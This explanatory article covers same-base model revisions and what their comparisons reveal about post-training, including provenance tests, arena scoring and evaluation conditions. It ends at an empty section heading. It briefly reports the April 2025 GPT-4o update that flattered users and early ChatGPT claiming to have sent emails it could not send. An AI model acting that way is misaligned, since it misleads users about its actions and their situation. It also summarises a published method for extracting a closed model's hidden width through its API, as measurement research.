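# Successive releases of the same base model as evidence of what post-training contributes

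## What a same-base revision is and what it can show

A large language model is a neural network that developers train in stages. The first and usually largest stage, pretraining, produces a base model with a broad command of text. Shorter stages, together called post-training, then turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and follows instructions. Developers often return to the same base model, post-train it differently, and release the result as a new version. Such a version is called a same-base revision, and it differs from the earlier release only in post-training.

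Pairs of releases that share a base model help show where progress in AI comes from. A model can improve because its developer pretrained a better network or made better use of an existing one, and companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to tell which. If two releases share a base and the newer one does better on the same test, a difference in pretraining cannot explain the gain.

### The stages of training

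A network's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In pretraining, a program feeds the network text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In symbols, training raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over trillions of tokens.

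The base model is the network as it stands when pretraining ends, before anyone trains it to act as an assistant. In Patel's 2024 podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, who then led post-training at OpenAI, said that a base model can generate anything that looks like a page from the web, in any persona. This makes it awkward to use, because it may follow a question with more questions, as a web page might.

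Mid-training continues next-token training on an existing base with selected or newer data. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe how developers at this stage shift from raw web text towards curated or synthetic material, lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and lengthen the passages the network can take in at once. The amount of mid-training varies widely. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, was mid-trained on 120 billion tokens after pretraining on 14.8 trillion, while Nemotron-4 was mid-trained on one trillion after eight trillion. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term lacks a standard definition. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly comes from an OpenAI job description of mid-2024.

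Post-training covers every later step that shapes behaviour and skills. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's usual order. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the network trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The next is reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own responses, reward signals rate them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Many developers add preference training, which moves the network towards the better answer in each of many pairs.

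Post-training alters the same weights that pretraining set, and a small amount of data can have a large effect. Early versions of ChatGPT would generate claims to have sent an email when they had no way to send one. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples were enough to correct this, and that the correction carried over to other abilities the model lacked. This suggests that post-training often directs knowledge the base model already has, though not all post-training necessarily works this way.

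Two developers have published the time each training stage took. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it in hours of graphics processor (GPU) use, GPUs being the chips that do the training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of days it took to train a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, one that writes out long working before it answers, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

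| Stage | DeepSeek-V3, GPU hours | Olmo 3 Think 32B, days |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | about 44.5 |
| Mid-training, including longer context | 119,000 | about 2.5 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | about 9 |
| Whole run at $2 per GPU hour | $5.576 million | $2.75 million |

Post-training took about 0.2% of the computing time for DeepSeek-V3, or $10,000 worth, and about 16% of the training days for Olmo 3 Think. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because DeepSeek left out the cost of earlier research and trial runs, while the nine days for Olmo include several attempts at each stage with different settings. Neither figure includes the work of the people who write and grade training examples.

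According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made it worthwhile to use much more for post-training. A revision from 2025 may therefore involve far more post-training than one from 2023, even if both kept the same base model.

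### Snapshots, and why developers revise

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* documentation lists three, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024, and an alias, gpt-4o, that points to the August snapshot. Anyone who tests a model by its alias needs to record which snapshot it pointed to at the time, because the alias can later point to a different one.

Anthropic included a date in its model names until the Claude 4.6 generation and has since left it out, but each name still refers to one fixed set of weights, according to *Model IDs and versioning*. Anthropic adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights can change, which occasionally causes slight changes in what users observe. Repeating a test on the same snapshot may therefore give a slightly different result.

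The most obvious reason to revise a model without a new pretraining run is cost, and another is time. A large pretraining run takes months, and Epoch AI argues that competition made OpenAI unwilling to wait for one before GPT-5. Developers also learn things after a release that they could not have known beforehand. The improvements Schulman listed were better data, more data, new kinds of annotation, and further rounds of deploying a model and collecting feedback on it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the model's first year. The updates were aimed at personality and helpfulness, and each involved new post-training.

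### The comparison as a natural experiment

The cleanest way to measure what a training stage contributes would be to train many large models that differ in one respect, but hardly anyone can afford that. Schulman said of pretraining data that researchers can run such trials on small models, but perhaps not at the size of GPT-4. Successive releases offer a natural experiment as a substitute. The developer has changed one part of the process for commercial reasons, and outsiders can compare the results.

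Its logic fits in one line:

score = f(base, post-training, test conditions)

Let an old release have base B₁, post-training P₁ and test conditions T₁, and a new release B₂, P₂ and T₂. The difference between their scores is the sum of three parts:

- f(B₂, P₂, T₂) − f(B₁, P₂, T₂), the effect of the new base;
- f(B₁, P₂, T₂) − f(B₁, P₁, T₂), the effect of the new post-training;
- f(B₁, P₁, T₂) − f(B₁, P₁, T₁), the effect of the new test conditions.

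When two releases share a base and are tested under the same conditions, the whole difference between their scores comes from post-training. If the base or the conditions changed, the published scores give only the combined effect and cannot show how much post-training contributed. Readers therefore have to ask whether the base is really the same.

Model names don't show whether two releases came from the same base model. Anthropic guarantees that one name always refers to one set of weights, but this doesn't establish whether Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 share a base. A release described as having new post-training may also have changed in other ways. OpenAI listed "fresher data" among the changes in its April 2025 GPT-4o update but did not specify the stage at which it added the data. If it did so in mid-training, the update is not a same-base revision, because the comparison would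 measure two stages at once. This matters in practice because mid-training can teach skills that people usually credit to post-training. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in their mid-training.

Comparing two releases also requires checking whether they were tested under the same conditions. These include the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the answer length allowed, the grading method, and the scaffold, which is the program that gives a model prompts, tools and repeated turns. Differences in these conditions can affect scores more than the change in training does. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which a corrected prompt template improved results more than reinforcement learning did. If a developer tests its new release with a better prompt than it used for the old one, it can report a gain that has little to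 do with training.

A score may not measure what its name suggests. Fixed test questions can leak into training data, and a later release has had more time to be trained on them. Ettinger and colleagues cite research on models whose mid-training data contained the test, where rewards unrelated to correct answers raised scores as much as genuine rewards did. Human preference can also be a poor guide to whether a model has become more useful. OpenAI's small-scale trials of the April 2025 update indicated that users liked it, but the company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished because the model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

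Even then, a comparison supports only a limited claim. The difference between P₂ and P₁ measures the gain from one post-training recipe over another. P₁ had already had a good deal of post-training, and the difference leaves out whatever that contributed. It also measures only the combined effect of the changes in a revision. OpenAI, for example, tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them, and its early assessment of the April update was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have done harm together. Developers also choose which candidates to release, and because published revisions have passed internal checks, they probably make the typical attempt look better than it is.

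### Benchmark scores and arena scores

Most comparisons use two kinds of score. One is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves, judged against known answers or by running the model's code. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a revision that Ettinger and colleagues made by extending the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think, scores 96.2% on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 57.5% on GPQA, a set of science questions. Equal gains in score do not mean equal progress, because going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's failures, while going from 90% to 95% removes half.

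An arena score comes from people's votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes the platform that made this method standard. A visitor writes any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer, a tie, or both bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. By January 2024 the platform had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. There is no answer key, so the score reflects whatever voters respond to, including the length and layout of an answer. A statistical correction called style control tries to adjust for length and layout.

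To turn votes into ratings, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to a paper by Zermelo in 1929, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, and notes that the Elo ratings of chess rest on it. Each model has a strength π, and A beats B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). Writing each strength as 10^(rating/400) and dividing top and bottom by π_A gives

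P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A−B)/400))

where A and B now stand for the two ratings. A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows the last step, in which Arena multiplies the fitted values by a scale factor and adds a starting value. That starting value is arbitrary, so a rating of 1,250 means nothing alone. Only the gap between two models on the same leaderboard has a meaning.

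Patel suggested to Schulman that GPT-4 had improved by 100 points since its release. For a gap of that size, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 is about 0.64, so the stronger model should win 64% of the votes. *GenAI Arena* (2024), a voting platform for generative models, uses the same example with ratings of 1200 and 1100. For a gap of 30 points, 10^(−30/400) is about 0.841, and the expected share is 54%.

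| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 30 | 54.3% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The bottom row corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, as stated in *ArtifactArena* (2026), a contest that uses the same scale. The shares are not quite win rates, because the formula doesn't account for ties. GenAI Arena splits each tie equally between the two models, so a model with 50% wins, 28% ties and 22% losses also has a 64% share.

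A lead of a few points on Arena deserves little attention because it takes many votes to distinguish a small lead from an even split. Using only direct votes between two models, it takes about 540 votes for a true 30-point lead to be two standard errors from an even split, and roughly 4,800 for a 10-point lead. These numbers are only a guide, since Arena's fit also uses votes against other models.

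Because successive snapshots arrive months apart, a change in the voters could also distort the comparison. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, which accounts for most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters had become harder to please, but they had not changed their minds about which model was better, and the gap between two models' arena scores depends on that preference.

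## Checking that two releases share a base model

Most companies that sell access to their models don't publish enough to confirm that two releases share a base model, so readers have to infer it. The useful evidence, from strongest to weakest, is:

1. published weights together with a training report
2. an explicit statement from the developer about the base
3. technical fingerprints, which are measurable traits that a model inherits from its base
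4. the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data end
5. price and speed
6. the product name

A reader can work down this list and stop at the first item that settles whether the releases share a base. Much of the evidence is better at ruling out a shared base than at confirming one. For example, a model normally keeps the network width of its base, so a difference in width nearly rules out a shared base, while matching widths may be a coincidence. The reader also has to check for further mid-training between the two releases.

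### Published weights and developer statements

An open-weight developer may release a base model, the assistant made from it, and a report on the steps in between, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. Anyone can then download the files and compare them.

A label on a downloadable file is only the uploader's claim, and some developers have a reason to hide where a model came from. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical startup that fine-tunes another company's model and avoids the licence terms by claiming to have pretrained it from scratch. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) cites reports that raise this suspicion about real models.

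For closed models, a developer's statement is usually the best evidence, and its exact wording matters. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in three sizes in April 2025. On the *Unsupervised Learning* podcast, Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI called the largest "a mid-train" and "a freshness update", and said that the mini and nano versions were new pretrains. A reader who had heard only that GPT-4.1 involved new pretraining would have been wrong about the largest model, which matters most. Pokrass did not identify the older base that OpenAI had mid-trained.

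Words such as "upgraded" and "next-generation" don't show whether the base model changed. OpenAI's statement that an update to GPT-4o involved new post-training is more useful, but it doesn't rule out that the update also involved mid-training.

### Tests that compare weights

When the weights of both models are public, a statistical test can check whether they share a base model without relying on the developer's word. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, base their approach on a network's initial random weights. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and their order doesn't affect the output as long as each unit keeps its own connections. If two networks began with separate random weights, the 17th unit in a layer of one should not particularly resemble the 17th unit in the same layer of the other. If one network descends from the other,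 further training has changed each unit but left it in the same position.

The test finds the best one-to-one matching between the units of the two models and measures how closely that matching preserves their order. For unrelated models every order is equally likely, so the test gives the exact probability that chance alone would produce the observed agreement. Zhu and colleagues applied it to 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, and it identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2 70B.

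Someone can defeat this test by shuffling a model's hidden units after training. A second version aligns the two models' units first, so it is robust to shuffling and can compare different architectures, but it doesn't give exact probabilities. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

Both versions of the test detect common descent, which is a broader relation than a shared base. The test still linked Llemma to Llama 2 after Llemma's developers had trained Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the number used in its original training. This shows that the test is robust, but also that a positive result cannot distinguish a model with new post-training from one whose developer resumed next-token training on a large scale.

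### Tests that compare outputs

A closed model can be studied only through its API, the interface by which programs send it prompts and receive its output. Nikolić and colleagues designed a test for this situation. It sends two models the same T short random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to predict, and computes

μ = (number of prompts on which both models give the same next token) / T

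Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so μ alone is weak evidence that two models are related. The test also measures how often the suspected descendant agrees with several control models that are not its parent. It reports a relationship only if the descendant agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control. In trials on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs it reported were related, and it found 80–90% of the related pairs.

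The largest of those models had four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Nikolić and colleagues also name two sources of error that matter for successive commercial releases. The first is that heavy fine-tuning can remove a model's resemblance to its parent, and recent revisions may involve a great deal of reinforcement learning. The second is that similar training data can make unrelated models resemble each other, and two separate bases from one company probably learned from much the same text. Comparisons with control models from other companies would not show how much agreement that shared text produces.

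*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, July 2026) tests whether two models are related by comparing their mistakes. It selects multiple-choice questions that a source model gets wrong consistently and confidently, and on which unrelated models seldom choose the same wrong answer. It then counts how often a second model repeats the source model's choice. In one demonstration with 40 such questions, the assistant version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched its base on 39, and an unrelated Qwen model matched that base on 10. With 40 random questions, the gap was much smaller, at 32 against 21.

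Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 770 pairs of models. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, it correctly identifies 87.8% of related ones, so a positive result is about 88 times as likely for a related pair as for an unrelated one. Choosing the test questions requires the source model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. Outsiders comparing two closed models normally don't have the logits for either, but the developer could run the test.

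*Provable Model Provenance Set* takes a list of candidates and returns a set of likely ancestors at a stated level of confidence. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the set included them 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. The method suits models with several ancestors, such as a merger of two networks, but it can only find ancestors on the list. OpenAI doesn't publish the base models behind its GPT releases, so an outsider could at best look for resemblances among the finished assistants.

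*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that tests through an API are generally much less reliable than tests on weights, because outputs vary more than the weights behind them. If the developer cooperates, outsiders could instead use the exact tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which rely on the order in which a model saw its training documents. A developer unwilling to release its data could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check a claim of descent. However, the tests need either a great deal of text from the suspected descendant or the retraining of several models.

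Subliminal learning is a less specific test of shared descent than it first appeared, because it can also occur between models with independent starting weights. In these experiments, researchers tune one model to favour a particular animal and have it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers can acquire the same preference. Early experiments found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that transfer might prove common origin. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested a much larger set of small open models and did find such transfer.

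When both models were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of the training runs raised the preference above every control run, and the median rise among those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their data in a different order, 19% of runs still raised the preference above every control run. The median rise in that case was only 0.8 points, but the largest was 61.1. Strong transfer that repeats across runs is therefore evidence of a shared base model, but a single successful run does not establish one.

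### The width of the network and the tokenizer

Some fingerprints come from the structure of the network. At its last step a language model multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix W, which produces one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · g(prompt)

Here g(prompt) is the internal list, and h is the hidden dimension, or width, of the network. h is far smaller than the vocabulary, which for GPT-4 contains about 100,000 tokens. Every output is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so at most h outputs can be linearly independent, no matter how many prompts there are.

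Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the width (hidden dimension) of language models from their outputs. They sent each model a number of random prompts larger than its width and counted the independent directions in its outputs. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width. The same method gave the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated that width at about 4,096.

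Ordinary post-training doesn't change a model's width, so two models with clearly different widths almost certainly come from different bases, unless the developer pruned one of them, as Meta did with Llama 3.1-8B. Equal widths are only weak evidence of a shared base. The first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has the same width as the OpenAI model, 4,096, though Meta and OpenAI trained them separately. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their method, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive, so this check is now hard to apply to the models for which it would be most useful.

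Other signatures identify one exact set of weights. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses a geometric constraint on a model's outputs, and *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) uses the orders in which a model can rank its tokens. Any change to the weights alters a ranking signature completely. These methods could show whether a company has silently replaced a snapshot, but two revisions of the same base would have different signatures, just as two unrelated models would.

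The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is easier to observe, since many companies publish theirs or at least report how many tokens a prompt used. A network learns a separate set of numbers for each token during pretraining. Replacing the vocabulary would discard those numbers, so a new tokenizer strongly suggests a new base. A shared tokenizer doesn't establish a shared base, because developers freely reuse tokenizers. The small Pythia models in the subliminal learning experiments share one tokenizer, though several started from different weights.

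### Cutoffs, prices and names

A base model contains no information about events after its pretraining data end. If two releases have the same knowledge cutoff, they may share a base, although a developer can train two networks on the same collection of text. If the newer release has a later cutoff, the developer either pretrained a new base or trained the old one on newer text.

The cutoff date in a developer's documentation is also a rough guide. The amount of text about an event keeps growing for months or years afterwards, so a model usually knows less about the period leading up to its official cutoff. Asking a model when particular people died and plotting its accuracy by month of death can show this. OpenAI lists a cutoff of 1 December 2025 for GPT-5.5, but one commentator who examined such a plot put the end of its pretraining data about a year earlier. A low score may instead reflect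 post-training, because some models treat recent dates as fictional or refuse to give a date they are unsure of.

Price and speed are evidence of a network's size because a larger network costs more to run. But a company can change its prices for commercial reasons, and engineering can make a model faster without changing the network. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.4 but generates tokens at the same speed. OpenAI attributes the speed partly to designing the model together with the Nvidia systems that run it. A better method of dividing the work among processors made token generation more than 20% faster by itself. An outsider might have concluded from the speed that the two networks were the same size, or from the price that GPT-5.5's was twice as large.

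Product names are the weakest evidence of a shared base model because companies choose them for marketing. The three GPT-4.1 models have different bases, and Meta used layers from Llama 3.1-8B in Llama 3.2-3B even though it gave the model a new version number. A dated snapshot under an unchanged name is slightly better evidence than a new version number, but only because companies tend to give a new network a new name.

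### Why mid-training blurs the category

A base that a developer has mid-trained again is neither a new base in the usual sense nor the old one unchanged. The formula from the previous section can make the consequence explicit. Suppose two releases start from the same pretraining run B and meet the same test conditions, but have different mid-training, M₁ and M₂, as well as different post-training, P₁ and P₂. The gain is then the sum of two parts:

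- f(B, M₂, P₂) − f(B, M₁, P₂), the effect of the new mid-training
- f(B, M₁, P₂) − f(B, M₁, P₁), the effect of the new post-training

The published scores show only the combined effect of mid-training and post-training. The effect of post-training alone could be larger than that total, because mid-training can make a model worse at some tasks.

No agreed amount of further training turns an old base model into a new one. Mid-training added less than 1% to DeepSeek-V3's pretraining tokens, about an eighth to Nemotron-4's, and more than a third to Llemma's. If the base was refreshed this way at all between two releases, the pair is not a clean comparison for measuring post-training. The refresh may not matter to someone forecasting what OpenAI will release next, since a refreshed base of the same size and design will have similar potential.

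The plots of death dates can sometimes reveal that a developer has mid-trained a model on newer text. Pretraining data contain little about the last months they cover, so accuracy falls for those months. Mid-training raises accuracy again for newer months, which leaves a dip where the original text ran out. Models with a dip in the same place probably share a pretraining run. Finding the dip requires only ordinary access to the model. However, nobody has measured how often this method gives a wrong answer, whereas Nikolić and colleagues did so for their test.

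### GPT-4, GPT-4o and the Claude 3.5 Sonnets

OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 are among the closed-model pairs with better evidence of a shared base. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help, had access to both versions and to the raw base model, gpt-4-base. In a study of how much post-training improves AI agents, it treated the differences among the three as successive stages of OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI gave METR technical support for this work, which makes a basic mistake about the models' origin less likely, but the identification is METR's and not a published statement by OpenAI.

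METR left out GPT-4's successor, GPT-4 Turbo, because it was "likely based on a different base model". If so, any gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo would have mixed the effects of changing the base model with those of changing the post-training. METR was only inferring that the base models differed, but it is reasonable to exclude a pair when there is doubt that they share one.

OpenAI's documentation lists the three dated snapshots of GPT-4o under one model. The company's statement about new post-training is also evidence of a shared base, but it was about ChatGPT updates, which may not correspond to the dated snapshots. The evidence for a shared base is weaker for the November snapshot, which some observers suspect is a smaller model.

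GPT-4.1's base model is harder to identify. Pokrass's account establishes that the largest version reused an older pretraining run, and GPT-4o's is the obvious candidate. Plots of death dates support this, because commentators find that GPT-4.1 has the late-2023 dip they would expect from GPT-4o's data. Some forecasters think GPT-4.1 is smaller than GPT-4o, which would require a different base. Even if the two models share a pretraining run, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of post-training, because OpenAI also mid-trained GPT-4.1.

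Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, at the same price. The name, the price and the four-month gap are consistent with a shared base model, but they are weak evidence by the ranking above. A company can give a new model an old name, and four months is long enough to finish a pretraining run that has already begun. Any figure for what post-training added between the two releases therefore depends on the assumption that they share a base.

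### The dispute over the GPT-5 series

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and five numbered successors by April 2026. The successors' listed details follow, with prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Release | Knowledge cutoff | Input / output price | Context length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 30 September 2024 | 1.25 / 10 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 August 2025 | 1.75 / 14 | 400,000 |
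| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 August 2025 | 1.75 / 14 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 August 2025 | 2.50 / 15 | 1,050,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 5 / 30 | 1,050,000 |

The common view that OpenAI pretrained no new base for this series until GPT-5.5 is poorly supported by the sources below. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* makes the claim in its headline but gives no source. GPT-4.5 was a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. OpenAI's launch text describes GPT-5.5's abilities, hardware and price but doesn't mention a new base. Neither does Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, which reports a press briefing by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. A commentator recalls Brockman saying in an interview that he thought of the model as a new pretrain, but a remembered paraphrase is weak evidence, and the wording would be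 an odd way to state a plain fact.

If The Next Web is right, each model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 used a pretraining run that OpenAI had already completed. That wouldn't show that they share a base, because some could descend from GPT-4o's base and others from GPT-4.5's.

A claim from the research firm SemiAnalysis often appears in the same argument. In *TPUv7*, Dylan Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the last new frontier model for which OpenAI had finished a full-scale pretraining run and "broadly deployed" the result. At least one reprint dropped the words about deployment, which allow for a later run that OpenAI completed but abandoned or released only in a limited way. SemiAnalysis published the claim on 28 November 2025, two weeks before GPT-5.2 came out, so it cannot show which base GPT-5.2 used, but it supports the view that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1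 still relied on an older base.

The rival view is that GPT-5.2 already had a new base. The commentator who argues this notes that the cutoff moved forward by 11 months and the price rose by 40%. By late 2025, OpenAI may also have had enough of Nvidia's newer chips, with more than twice the memory per server, to make a larger model practical. It would have wanted to try a new network design on a smaller model before committing to one as large as GPT-5.5. The news site The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had been solving problems in its pretraining, though it isn't clear which release that work led to. The commentator concedes that each of these arguments is weak on its own.

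In the plots of death dates, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 appear to share the dip in late 2023, while GPT-5.2 lacks it. If OpenAI had only mid-trained the older base again, the dip would probably persist unless the new text covered those months thoroughly. GPT-5.2 instead has a deeper dip between mid-2024 and mid-2025, which may mean that its mid-training went badly or that it answers questions about recent events too cautiously.

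Benchmark gains alone cannot show whether the releases share a base model. Sceptics argue that the improvements across the series were modest and came with some regressions, as they would expect from more reinforcement learning on one base. But new pretraining followed by restrained post-training could produce the same pattern. A company that wants to avoid abrupt jumps could release each new base with just enough post-training to overtake its predecessor, then add more in later versions.

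The evidence leans weakly towards a new base for GPT-5.2, mainly because of the missing dip. Either way, the 11-month change in cutoff rules out a simple same-base revision, since OpenAI must have either pretrained a new network or trained the old one on a substantial amount of newer text. The later step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex looks like a better test of post-training, because the two models have the same cutoff, price and context length. GPT-5.4 is more doubtful as a test. Its context is more than twice as long, which usually takes further mid-training, and its accuracy on death dates has a peak in early 2025 that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks.

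In the table below, "documented" means that published weights or an explicit developer statement establish the shared base. "Probable" means that weaker evidence points to a shared base, "disputed" means that the weaker evidence conflicts, and "unlikely" means that the best evidence points to different bases. The last column gives the main reason the gain may not come from post-training alone.

| Pair | Shared base | Main grounds | Caution |
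|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Documented | Open weights and training report | None; the revision extended reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its March 2025 revision | Documented | Open weights and developer statement | Published scores may use different test conditions |
| GPT-4, March and June 2023 | Probable | METR tested both alongside the base | No published confirmation from OpenAI |
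| GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | Unlikely | METR's judgement | Base and post-training both changed |
| GPT-4o, May and August 2024 | Probable | One model in OpenAI's documentation | Possible mid-training |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 | Disputed | Same documentation, but suspicion of a smaller model | Possible change of network |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Disputed | Older base, which OpenAI did not identify | OpenAI confirmed mid-training |
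| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June and October 2024 | Probable | Name, price and short interval | Weak evidence only |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Probable | Similar knowledge by date | No developer statement cited |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Disputed | Press claim against cutoff and missing dip | New base or extensive mid-training |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Probable | Same cutoff, price and context length | Possible new mid-training |
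| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | Probable | Same cutoff | Longer context suggests mid-training |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Unlikely | Press claim, later cutoff and doubled price | Base and post-training probably both changed |

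## Comparing the two Claude 3.5 Sonnets under the same test conditions

According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, up from 33.4% for the June version. Post-training is the most likely cause of this gain if the two releases share a base model, which they probably do, and if Anthropic tested both in the same way.

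SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, a model receives the project's code from just before the developers resolved it, and has to edit that code. Hidden tests then check that the edit fixes the problem and that the rest of the program still works. The score is the share of issues on which every test passes.

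### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison uses the same tasks, prompt, scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts and grader. A change in any of them can create or hide a gain.

METR's time horizons show how much the choice of tasks matters. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and revised 53, then retested several existing models. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for a GPT-4 model from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and random variation between runs. GPT-5's horizon is about 16 times the older model's on the old task set and about 59 times on the new one. Dividing GPT-5's estimate from the new set by the older model's estimate from the old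 set would give a factor of 25, which is wrong for both sets.

Prompts usually matter less, but changing the prompt can still affect a score more than a small improvement between models does. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published with the October release, gives scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, under several prompts. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and included no worked examples, the June model scored 88.3% and the October model 89.3%. With five worked examples, they scored 90.4% and 90.5%. If both models get the same prompt, the gain is 1.0 points without examples and 0.1 points with them. If only the October model gets the examples, the gain appears to be 2.2 points. If only the June model gets them, the October model appears to be 1.1 points worse.

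A model's test score depends partly on the tools and number of steps it is allowed. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Anthropic gave the October model only screenshots, although the benchmark also allows a text description of the screen. The model completed 14.9% of tasks with the standard limit of 15 steps, and 22% after Anthropic raised the limit to 50 and improved the prompt. If Anthropic had tested an older model with the standard limit and the newer one with the higher limit, part of the difference in their scores would have come from the extra steps.

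The number of attempts changes both the scores and the gap between the models. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, the June model scored 9.6% with single answers and 16.7% when Anthropic took the most common of 64 answers. The October model scored 16.0% and 27.6%, a gain of 6.4 points with single answers and 10.9 points with 64. The June model with 64 attempts did slightly better than the October model with one.

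METR found something similar on long machine-learning tasks. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Beth Barnes described replacing one eight-hour attempt with separate 30-minute attempts and keeping the best result. This helped the new Sonnet more than the old one. Without it, the two models' results were not very different.

Repeated attempts also allow different definitions of success. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, then over k independent attempts

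- pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k, the chance that all succeed, is pᵏ

If a revision raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, a developer using four attempts per task could truthfully report a gain of about 5 points on pass@4 (from 93.8% to 99.2%) or about 18 points on pass^4 (from 6.3% to 24.0%).

Graders can be faulty too. When Anthropic examined failed SWE-bench runs, it found some in which the model had behaved correctly but the test environment was set up wrongly or had applied a patch twice. If a developer fixes such faults before testing a new model but keeps the old model's earlier score, the measured gain will include the effect of the fixes. The simplest safeguard is to test both models again with the same code.

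### How certain the 15.6-point gain is

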